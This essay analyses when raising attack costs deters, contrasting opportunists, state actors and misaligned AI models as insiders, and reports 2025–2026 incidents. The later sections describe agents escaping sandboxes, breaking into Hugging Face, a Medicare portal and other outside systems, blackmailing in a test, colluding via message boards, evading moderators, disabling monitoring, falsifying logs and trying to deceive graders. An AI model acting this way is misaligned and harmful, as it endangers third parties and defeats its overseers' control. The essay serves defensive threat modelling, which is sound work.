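# When raising the cost of attack does not deter: misaligned AI models and state actors as persistent insiders

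## How making attacks costly protects a system

Few computer security tools make a break-in impossible. Most make it slow, expensive or tedious, and defenders expect the intruder to give up or try another target. This works fairly well against ordinary thieves. It is much less clear that it works against an attacker who does not give up and is already inside the system. An intelligence service that has gained entry to a network may fit that description, and so may a misaligned AI model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer or user did not intend. To tell which defenses fail against these attackers, we first need to understand how raising the cost of an attack protects a system.

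A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent. An *exploit* is a working method, often a small program, for taking advantage of a vulnerability. A *threat model* is a written statement of who may attack, what they want, what they can do and what access they start with. A bank might write separate threat models for a stranger on the internet who wants money and starts with no access, and for a clerk who can already open customer files, because defenses that work against the stranger may do nothing to stop the clerk.

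*Deterrence by difficulty* is protection that works because the attacker decides the attack is not worth its cost and stops. The vulnerability can still be exploited, so the protection depends on that decision.

### The arithmetic of an attack

Someone who attacks for money should go ahead only if

p × V > C

where p is the chance that a try succeeds, V is the value of the prize and C is the cost of a try. Take an online account worth $200 and an attack that works one time in 100. A try is worth at most $2. If each try costs the attacker 50 cents, the attack pays; a defense that adds $5 to the cost ends it. Now keep the odds and change the prize to something worth $1 billion. A try is worth up to $10 million, and the same $5 is irrelevant.

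Attackers have costs beyond the break-in. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), Cormac Herley included the cost of finding suitable victims and of turning access into cash, and averaged the gain over all attempts, including failed ones. In his account, cost is what mainly limits attackers.

How much security is enough, then? Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, tried to put a figure on it. They considered a thief who finds an unreported vulnerability in a widely sold program and uses it to rob one organization after another. Each theft brings in the expected loot minus the expected punishment. Each theft also carries some chance of exposing the exploit, after which the manufacturer repairs the flaw and the spree ends. Adding up the whole series gives the value of the exploit to the thief:

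(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × penalty) ÷ chance of exposure per theft

Suppose a successful theft yields $10,000, half of attempts succeed, nobody goes to prison, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of exposing the exploit. The exploit is then worth $50,000. Doubling the chance of exposure reduces that to $25,000, so a thief who would have to spend $30,000 to find the flaw no longer has a reason to look for it. Detection deters this thief by reducing the number of future thefts, even though it doesn't help the victims already robbed. An attacker who wants a single target has no future thefts to lose, because the exploit needs to work only once.

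Schechter and Smith also concluded that an organization can still be a target when breaking in costs more than a thief could take from it, because the thief can spread that cost over every other organization that runs the same software.

### Work factor

A defense's *work factor* is the effort an attacker needs to defeat it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a founding paper on the design of secure systems, took the idea from analysts of physical security, who compare the cost of getting around a mechanism with the likely attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Typing every guess at a terminal would take weeks, so the password may well be adequate against someone who has to do that. But Saltzer and Schroeder thought it only a minor barrier in industrial espionage or military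 security, where an attacker might have a computer that tries a million guesses a second and finishes in under half a second.

A password's work factor means little unless we specify who is attacking and from where. *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* gives two thresholds. A password is probably safe from someone guessing through the login page if it can survive about a million guesses (10⁶). To be safe from someone who has stolen the site's password file and can test guesses offline, it must survive about 10¹⁴. Extra strength between those thresholds gives the user almost no more protection. A password that can survive a billion guesses (10⁹) is a thousand times stronger than it needs to be against guessing through the login page, but an offline attacker can still guess it easily.

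Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of the measure and set it apart from their eight main design principles because it fits computers only imperfectly. Systematic trial and error cannot defeat many protection mechanisms, so an attacker has to wait for an accidental hardware failure or look for a mistake in the implementation. Nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take, so the defender has no number to compare with the attacker's budget. A long wait also does little to deter an attacker who has years available and no better use for them.

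### Why most people are never attacked

Security textbooks traditionally start with one defender and one attacker, who keeps trying attacks until one works or none are left. The defender must therefore block all of them. Economists of security call this a *weakest-link* defense because the easiest way in determines the outcome, so blocking all attacks but one protects the system no better than blocking none.

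Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that most internet users cannot have a determined personal attacker. He counted two billion users, so even if there were two million attackers, which he thought generous, each would have a thousand users to attend to. The idea that every user faces a determined attacker also conflicts with experience, since most people neglect most precautions and come to no regular harm.

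A *scalable* attack, such as mass phishing email, costs little more against a million people than against a thousand. A *targeted* attack takes effort for each victim, so its cost doubles when the number of victims doubles. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares the two using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign merely broke even, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage effort on each person could have reached 386 people for the same money. In one experiment, tailoring phishing emails raised their success rate from 16 percent to 72 percent, but that 4.5-fold gain does little to make up for reaching roughly 900,000 times fewer people. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and a way to identify them.

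Attackers have trouble identifying profitable victims. If one person in 10,000 is profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible trait that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everybody else. For comparison, mammograms, which have decades of research behind them, flag patients who have the disease about 14.5 times as often as patients who do not, according to figures Herley cited. Collecting the money is also hard. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs accomplices to pass the money on by a route that banks cannot reverse, and each accomplice can be used for one or two transfers. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned $2.7 million from it.

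Scalable attackers avoid the problem of choosing by attacking everyone, but they run into a different obstacle. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, showed that such an attacker faces a *sum-of-effort* defense, in which the precautions of the whole crowd decide whether the attack pays. Leaving aside the bank's own fraud checks, an attack on N people is profitable only if

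p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N > C(N)

where each p is one person's chance of falling for the attack, each G is the gain from that person and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N. One of their examples is the person who uses a dog's name as a password. Put invented figures on it: among a million users, 100 have such a password on an account worth $200, and finding out the name of a dog costs five cents a user. The attacker would collect $20,000 and spend $50,000. Nobody runs the attack, and the 100 careless users go unharmed because the other 999,900 chose differently. They are free riders on other people's effort.

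This changes when the attacker wants one particular person. The sum then has only one term, other potential victims no longer provide protection, and the attacker looks for the method with the best chance of success for its cost. The person's security again depends on the weakest link. Florêncio and Herley wrote that such a person "can indeed afford to neglect no defense".

They acknowledged leaving out attackers moved by revenge, curiosity or fame, attackers who value an asset beyond its price, and *advanced persistent threats*, the industry's name for well-resourced groups that work on a chosen organization over a long period. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the preprint of his 2014 article, likewise called the traditional model "appropriate in high-assurance settings", where the owner cannot tolerate a single failure. His algebra allows for the same exception. If the gain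 is infinite or the cost is zero, the profit rule constrains nobody and the defender is back to blocking everything. Herley added that neither ever quite happens, and he is right that even governments have budgets. But in the billion-dollar example above, a finite gain is enough to make the attack worthwhile because it far exceeds the cost of overcoming the obstacle.

Herley's argument explains well why consumer crime does less damage than the state of consumer security would suggest, but it gives no reassurance to anyone an attacker has already singled out. Which targets are worth attacking also changes with the cost of an attack, C. In *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda summarizes a 2025 argument by Carlini and colleagues that language models could make thousands of niche programs worth attacking by cutting the cost of finding their flaws.

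### Displacement to easier victims

An attacker deterred by one defense may switch to another method. When British banks replaced signatures with a chip and a PIN for card payments, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) reports that the banks had not foreseen how fast the fraudsters would change tactics. The fraudsters kept cloning British cards, but now used them to withdraw money from cash machines abroad that lacked the new checks. Fraud on purchases made without the physical card, such as online purchases, rose far above the banks' forecasts, and many banks later began issuing devices that check the PIN for online payments too. Shops gained a good deal from chip and PIN, but banks gained less because some of the fraud came back to them through other kinds of transactions.

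In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender faces a list of possible attacks and decides each round which to block. The attacker knows the cost of every attack and uses the cheapest one still open, but only if it is profitable. In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million and a successful attack causes a loss of $25,000. There are 25 possible attacks, of which the cheapest costs $15,000 and each further one costs $1,000 more. A defender who knows these costs does best to block eleven attacks, and then suffers no attacks.

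Fourteen ways into the system are still open at that point. The cheapest costs $26,000, which is more than the $25,000 at stake, so an attacker seeking profit has no reason to use any of them. An attacker who valued the prize at $40,000 would find all fourteen worth using.

Real defenders seldom know which attack is cheapest. Böhme and Moore found that under moderate uncertainty it can be sensible to buy fewer defenses at first, then fix the weak points that attacks reveal. In their example, a defender who must decide everything in advance blocks twelve attacks and suffers a breach in 2.4 percent of rounds. One who can add defenses later starts by blocking nine and suffers a breach in 6.1 percent of rounds, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2 to 52.8 percent. Waiting is reasonable when a breach costs a fortieth of the asset, but not when the first breach could destroy all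 of it, because there may be no later round in which to add defenses.

### What has to be true of the attacker

Deterrence by difficulty needs three assumptions, and each can fail without the others.

Raising the cost of an attack deters only attackers who weigh that cost. Schechter and Smith assumed that thieves will not stage an attack they expect to lose money on. They treated terrorists separately because terrorists benefit from the damage itself and are likely to believe they have less to lose if caught.

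Making a target harder to attack than its neighbors diverts an attacker only if the attacker also has other victims to turn to. An *opportunistic attacker*, an outsider who wants any profitable victim, has millions of them. But a business rival who would profit from one company's troubles has no alternative target, even if the rival carefully weighs expense against gain. The same is true of any *persistent adversary*, an attacker set on one target who keeps trying after failures.

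Finally, the attacker must start outside the defenses. An *insider* is a person or program that has legitimate access and may misuse it. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that the "intruder" in a shared computer may be one of its legitimate users, and considered this the biggest complication in protecting such a machine. Schechter and Smith noted that partners, users and administrators need access to do their work, and that this access lowers their cost of breaking the rules. A defense that raises the cost of getting in, whether by $5 or $5 million, adds nothing to the costs of someone who already has access.

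## How an opportunist, a state service and a misaligned model differ as attackers

Whether those assumptions hold depends on the attacker, so a defender needs a threat model before judging any defense. "Sophisticated adversary" is too vague, because one reader pictures a criminal gang and another a foreign intelligence service, and they then disagree about every defense on the list without seeing why. A usable threat model includes particulars such as how much money and how many people the attacker has, and what happens to the attacker when an attempt fails.

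*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how AI companies can protect their technical secrets, uses five levels of attacker that an earlier RAND study defined. An opportunistic professional is one capable person with several weeks, up to $10,000 and no access to the organization. A standard operation by a leading state service is about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states is 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion. The budgets of *state actors*, meaning intelligence services and other groups working for a government, can therefore differ a hundredfold, so a threat model should specify which level of state actor the defender has in mind.

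RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates, which have about ten professionals and up to $1 million. An insider has far less money and skill but starts with access to sensitive resources. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures overlap only partly. The scale is therefore more helpful for deciding how much to spend than for deciding which defenses to buy, since some defenses, such as a lock on the front door, slow a syndicate but not an employee.

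### Persistence, inside position and being software

Discussions of dangerous attackers often run three properties together.

A *persistent* attacker does not quit or switch victims. The US standards agency NIST adds, in its definition of advanced persistent threats, that they adapt as the defender resists. A foreign service that has spent three years failing to enter a network is persistent but not yet an insider.

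*Inside position* means starting with an insider's access and usually some knowledge of the organization. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) points out that personnel security's definition of an insider fits AI as well as people. An insider need not be a persistent adversary. For example, a clerk might copy one customer's file and never do it again.

The last property is *being software*. An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a code editor, a browser or a command line. It is cheap to run and works fast, and its operator can run many copies at once. It has no body, and no career or liberty to lose. This property, too, can occur alone. A criminal might use an agent to send phishing emails to a million strangers. That attacker is software, but it starts outside and isn't targeting anyone in particular.

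Persistence and an inside position each defeat deterrence that relies on making attacks harder. A misaligned model also weakens it because, as software, it can make each attempt at a lower cost. Suppose a defense adds $5 to the cost of every attempt because it takes up ten minutes of a person's time. If an agent can do the same work for five cents, the defense adds only five cents.

A state service can gain an inside position by breaking in or recruiting an employee, and it can run its own AI agents. Defenders therefore need separate threat models for a state actor before and after entry. A misaligned model that a company deploys is already software and has an inside position from its first day, so only its persistence is uncertain.

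### Four attackers compared

In the table below, E (established) marks what someone has observed or what is part of the attacker's definition. A (assumed) marks planning figures, forecasts and guesses. RAND's figures for attackers' budgets and headcounts are marked A because they describe attackers to plan against, not audited operations.

| | Opportunistic outsider | State actor | Human insider | Misaligned model inside a company |
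|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Money, from any victim (E) | Secrets, sabotage or a lasting foothold at a chosen target (E) | Personal gain, a grievance or service to a foreign state (E) | Finishing a task by forbidden means (E); lasting power or escape from control (A) |
| Budget | Up to $10,000 (A) | $10 million to $1 billion (A) | Far below a crime syndicate's $1 million (A) | Computing time the company already pays for (E); more that it diverts (A) |
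| Number of tries | Many, spread over many victims (E) | Repeated tries at one target, over a long period (E) | Few, because discovery usually ends the access (A) | Possibly thousands, hidden among ordinary actions (A) |
| Starting access | None (E) | None at first; later, whatever it captures (E) | Whatever the job requires (E) | Similar to an employee's at four leading AI companies in early 2026 (E); similar elsewhere (A) |
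| Knowledge of the defenses | What is public (A) | Detailed, after long study (A) | Good for the insider's own part of the organization (E) | Good, if its training data included internal code or documents (A) |
| Number of attackers | One person or a small group (A) | About 100 to 1,000 people (A) | One or a few among many honest employees (A) | Up to every running copy (A) |
| What failure costs them | The time and money spent on the try (E) | Exposed tools and a lost foothold; staff have legal cover at home (A) | The job, and possibly prison (E) | No job or liberty (E); retraining or shutdown, which it may or may not act to avoid (A) |
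| Physical reach | None in practice (A) | Staff who can enter buildings and tamper with equipment (E) | Offices, devices and papers (E) | None of its own (E); people it persuades to help (A) |

The assumption about the model's goal matters most, because the model's persistence depends on that goal. METR, a research group that tests AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. So there is good evidence of agents pushing past obstacles within a task, but much less of agents pursuing one hostile aim across tasks, as a state service does.

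The same agents were weak at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months, so a threat model written now should not assume that it will hold beyond early 2026.

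Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares spies on an AI company's staff with misaligned models, and lists collusion as the first difference. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, a colleague picked at random to check the spy's work is almost certainly honest. But if the company asks a second copy of a misaligned model to check the first, the second may well have the same aim. The model also takes far more actions in total than a spy does, so a few harmful ones are easier to hide.

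A misaligned model is in some ways easier to defend against than a spy. Spies go home, use the internet unobserved and can meet the government officers who direct them, while a company can try to monitor everything a model does and control what it reads. The company can also erase a model's memory and test it with many variations of the same trap. Catching a model even once lets researchers run follow-up experiments on its behavior, whereas a company that catches one spy may still miss the others. Redwood Research thought spies were much more likely to appear. It put the chance of foreign governments trying to steal the technology at roughly 80 percent, and the chance of models deceiving their developers at roughly 25 percent. If both appeared, it would worry more about the models.

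These differences count against the stronger claim by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, that the potential insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. They define an insider by two elements, authorized access and actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends the damage. Models in the US government have authorized access. The Department of War has put them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. As evidence of damaging actions, Pistillo and colleagues rely largely on misbehavior in controlled tests, which they acknowledge does not necessarily predict what models do once deployed.

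The claim is reasonable if it concerns harm, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. But it is misleading as a guide to choosing defenses, because the human insider and the model differ in most rows of the table. For example, the prospect of prison may deter a clerk but not a model, which cannot be imprisoned.

### Security from outsiders and security from insiders

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that organizations practice two quite different kinds of security, and that AI models working inside a company fit neither well.

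Facebook has an extremely large number of users, and each needs to do only a few kinds of things. Its software must never reveal a stranger's private messages, whatever a user types into the box for a new post. Amazon's cloud business has a harder version of this problem, because customers may run any code they like on a rented machine but still must not be able to reach another customer's private files. Fixed, automatic rules enforce these limits, so no employee has to review what each user does.

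Neither company can treat its engineers like this. Engineers write the code that enforces the rules, and some of them can access machines that hold users' data. It is hard to write a fixed rule that allows every useful change to a program and forbids every harmful one. Companies therefore have a second engineer read new code before it goes live, and they require several people to approve a sensitive command. These checks take people's time, but they are practical because there are far fewer engineers than users. Insiders also get less practice at defeating the checks, because an employer can fire anyone it catches or have them arrested.

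Shlegeris described these as two ends of a spectrum. Companies have staff who investigate odd events, hoping to catch outside hackers, and they build safe internal tools so that engineers rarely need unrestricted access.

He claims that AI models doing the work of engineers combine the hard parts of guarding against insiders and outsiders. They need the broad access of insiders, so fixed rules cannot cover everything they do, and they outnumber the people guarding against them, as outsiders do. If a company had 500 engineers and 50,000 agents, and each agent made ten changes a day that each needed five minutes of human review, the reviews would take about 41,700 hours a day. The engineers, working eight-hour days and doing nothing else, would have 4,000 hours.

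Shlegeris found that security staff at AI companies often pictured agents as outsiders working through a small, carefully restricted set of tools. He guessed that this setup would prove impractical for the work the companies wanted done, but said he was unsure.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which ranks what the field should do next, repeats the claim that internal AI systems combine "the hard parts of both". The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, and its authors come from the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organizations. Shlegeris is one of the co-authors, however, so this is weaker confirmation than it might appear.

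Gekker and colleagues mainly discuss agents that attack the systems hosting them "at the direction of an attacker", who might be a criminal, a disloyal employee, a state service or another AI system. They add that most of the same work would help if a model attacked with nobody directing it. If the attacker behind a hijacked agent is a person with a budget, a location and something to lose, the defender can also look for that person and perhaps deter them, but there may be nobody behind a misaligned model.

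They also list tasks that agents cannot do without human help, such as plugging in a USB device, following an employee through a secure door or reading a password from a notebook. In a separate section on permissions, they recommend giving each agent a short-lived identity with access for one task, instead of all the access of the person who delegated the work. If companies did that everywhere, agents would no longer have the broad access that Shlegeris assumes.

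Several authors have a commercial interest here. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies, and another author co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents. The agenda discloses both, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether such interests had shaped the recommendations.

### How much access an agent needs

An agent has inside access only because somebody granted it. A company could limit that access by applying *least privilege*, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles, which gives every program and user only the access needed for the job at hand. A misaligned model limited in this way might have little access worth misusing.

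Ordinary practice gives this view some support. Most software companies deny developers full control of the servers that customers depend on, even though developers would work faster with it. Agents should in some ways be easier to restrict than people, who may get frustrated and quit if they have to request permission for every small step. There also seems to be plenty of access to remove. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent to what its current task needs and requiring explicit authorization for anything more.

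Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of such limits. The test used 600 written tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending external email. High-risk permissions counted for three points each, medium-risk ones for two and low-risk ones for one, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure score of 31.

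Limiting each agent to what its department might need removed 27.9 percent of that exposure, leaving about 22 points. Noyan then added a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed. Together the two limits removed 84.4 percent, leaving about 5 points on average. Much of the reduction came from setting limits task by task, which is rarely practical for employees but possible for agents because they receive their tasks as text.

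The system also withheld at least one needed permission in 21 percent of the test tasks, so those tasks would fail or a person would have to step in. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system ready for use should do this in fewer than 10 percent of tasks. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrongly withheld permissions in only 11 percent of tasks at the standard setting, but it granted more permissions that the tasks did not need. The 84.4 percent figure also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it counts permissions removed by mistake as reduced exposure.

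The case for broad access is that agents are valuable for flexible work, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes. This tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the outset. An agent that answers billing questions can manage with a short list of permissions, but one asked to find out why a large program has slowed down cannot know in advance which files, logs and machines it will need to look at. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) similarly observes that precise limits suit agents that use a set of well-defined tools better than those that operate a whole computer, phone or browser. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that agents need deep access, much as employees do, so rigid boundaries cannot be the only protection.

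An agent could start with few permissions and ask for more, but somebody has to judge the requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Perhaps most of those requests were sensible, but people who approve requests that often may also have stopped reading them.

Narrow permissions can also combine to give broader access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve another agent's request to open it. A reviewer who checks each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong with either agent.

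The law firm Akerman, summarizing METR's work, reports that agents at the four companies had permissions and oversight comparable to an employee's. METR saw none of the four impose strict, universal limits on what agents could access, though one gave its agents separate logins with tailored access. The companies chose broad access, but this evidence doesn't show that they needed to, because it doesn't measure how much of the same work agents could have done with less. Shlegeris's premise therefore describes the leading companies well, but the claim that useful work requires such access remains a judgment, and probably a better one for open-ended research than for routine office tasks.

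A defender can write a threat model without settling this, because being an insider is a matter of degree. Noyan's own threat model is a compromised or misaligned agent acting within the permissions it has received, so even a tightly limited agent is an insider for whatever it can reach. For example, an agent might be able to read part of a company's code, run tests on an isolated machine and propose changes for an engineer to approve. It is an insider for that code but not for the payroll. The threat model should list what the agent can read, change and approve today, including what it could obtain through other agents, and should be updated whenever someone gives the agent more access.

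## Deciding whether an AI model should be treated as an attacker

A defender who knows what an agent can reach still needs evidence of whether it would misuse that access. METR's study of early 2026 found that agents overstepped their limits to finish tasks but showed little sign of a hostile aim that lasted from one task to the next. Since July 2026, companies and governments have disclosed several cases in which agents acted against real organizations, so defenders now have much more evidence.

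### An experiment from 2025

The best-known earlier evidence is an experiment on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company, with an ordinary business goal and permission to send messages unsupervised. The models then read that the company was about to replace them, or that its plans now conflicted with their goal. In one scenario, they also found evidence of an executive's affair. Many models used it to blackmail the executive, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs in one version.

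The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their position or their goal, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far less often in runs where it wrote that it suspected a test. The experiment shows that blackmail is possible, but it can't reliably show how often it would happen. Later testing has not solved this problem. Anthropic acknowledged that the misalignment it found in its own models in 2026 was more severe than its pre-release tests had indicated.

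### Agents that crossed a network boundary

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran the agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, to keep them off the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that are on in its customers' versions.

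According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test. OpenAI's technical report adds that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. It reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

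OpenAI also let outsiders examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep each one isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Because they relied for much of the reading on AI agents running on one of the two models involved in the attack, they warn that their account probably contains errors.

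The events just before the attack are at least as informative about deterrence. Agents had already taken control of the package service in late June, and their traffic crashed it on July 4. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, revoked the agents' credentials and moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased their messages. It resumed testing on July 7, and by July 9 agents had found another way to leave messages and another way onto the internet. These agents were new runs, but the model behind most of them had been in training while the first message board was up, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of probing. Persistence can therefore outlast any single agent, and erasing the messages probably did not change what the model had learned.

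Anthropic also relied on isolation, but a configuration mistake meant it was never in place. Four of its models worked on hacking exercises an outside partner built. The models had to retrieve a hidden string from a target machine in a fictional scenario, and each prompt said there was no internet access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
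- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realized they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

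Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on July 30 and found the fourth later. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, so such conduct seems rare overall. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts contained enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. Most of the agents presumably had no opportunity to attack anyone, so the search is weak evidence of how often an agent misbehaves when it has the opportunity.

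### Agents that already had internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had isolated its own systems from the agents, and no agent tried to break into them. To protect everyone else, AISI relied on the models staying on task, backed by general security monitoring.

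In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The activity began on July 25. Staff found it after an alert on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

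All of these cases began with a request to hack something, but the breach of an Australian government website began with a research task, so it is harder to dismiss as peculiar to hacking tests. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried different techniques to get the data, and in June it entered the Medicare statistics portal without authorization. It opened both public and non-public files, so the portal's access controls had failed to stop it. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and emailed the government on September 10. By September 24, when the prime minister announced the breach, investigators had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information.

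OpenAI's technical report describes an even more routine task. In May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open, and it tried and failed to get them by breaking through the package service. Anthropic considers the behavior it saw unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack, which may be true of its own models, but OpenAI's agents behaved similarly during office work.

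The agents did not always stop when people intervened. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents that were using a German wiki to communicate. When moderators began deleting their pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had also weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it.

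### Pursuing a task or pursuing harm

The simplest explanation is that agents treat an obstacle, including a security control, as part of the problem they have to solve. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If the agents had simply wanted to attack someone, the difficulty of their tasks should have made little difference.

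Some agents also showed restraint. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said that whenever it sent a destructive command to the cloud provider, it used a setting that only simulates the result. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

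But the agents were not simply mistaken about what their users wanted. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and that ethical doubts very rarely limited what they did. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, and a few declined. None tried to alert a human, and they hardly ever considered it.

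The agents also drifted from their original tasks. Many already had the string they needed but believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained it, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the string. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. A defender therefore cannot assume that an agent will stop once it has what its user asked for.

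A model with a stable hostile aim, which it pursues across unrelated tasks and hides between them, is still hypothetical. None of the investigators found one in these incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against a user's intention, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. But deception does not establish a hostile aim, because an agent may also deceive people to finish its task. AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone confronted it in public, but AISI traced the behavior to the challenge that AISI had set for the agent.

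This absence of evidence is not very reassuring. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and a model with a hidden aim would have reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

A model's stated reasons are also an unreliable guide. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as the models repeatedly wrote. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stood down only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements alone. One set of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident because they accepted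 the claim that the setting was simulated. The internal research model may also have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

An agent's activity records may be unreliable evidence of its motives, because the agent can falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, apparently only as small tests. OpenAI, however, wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts disagree, though they may describe different logs.

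### How much poor configuration explains

Many of these incidents also involved ordinary mistakes by the people running the tests. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. OpenAI attributed two further incidents, at outside testing partners, to a combination of test configurations, controls and the models' growing abilities.

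People at OpenAI also missed chances to intervene. An internal team saw agents using the message board in late May. An alert on June 27 led responders to the board again, and they advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get.

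Configuration explains Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws unknown at the time. Configuration also does not explain why models behaved so differently in the same exercise. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five models took none in the remaining 44. These numbers are small, and the models may not have faced the same mix of challenges.

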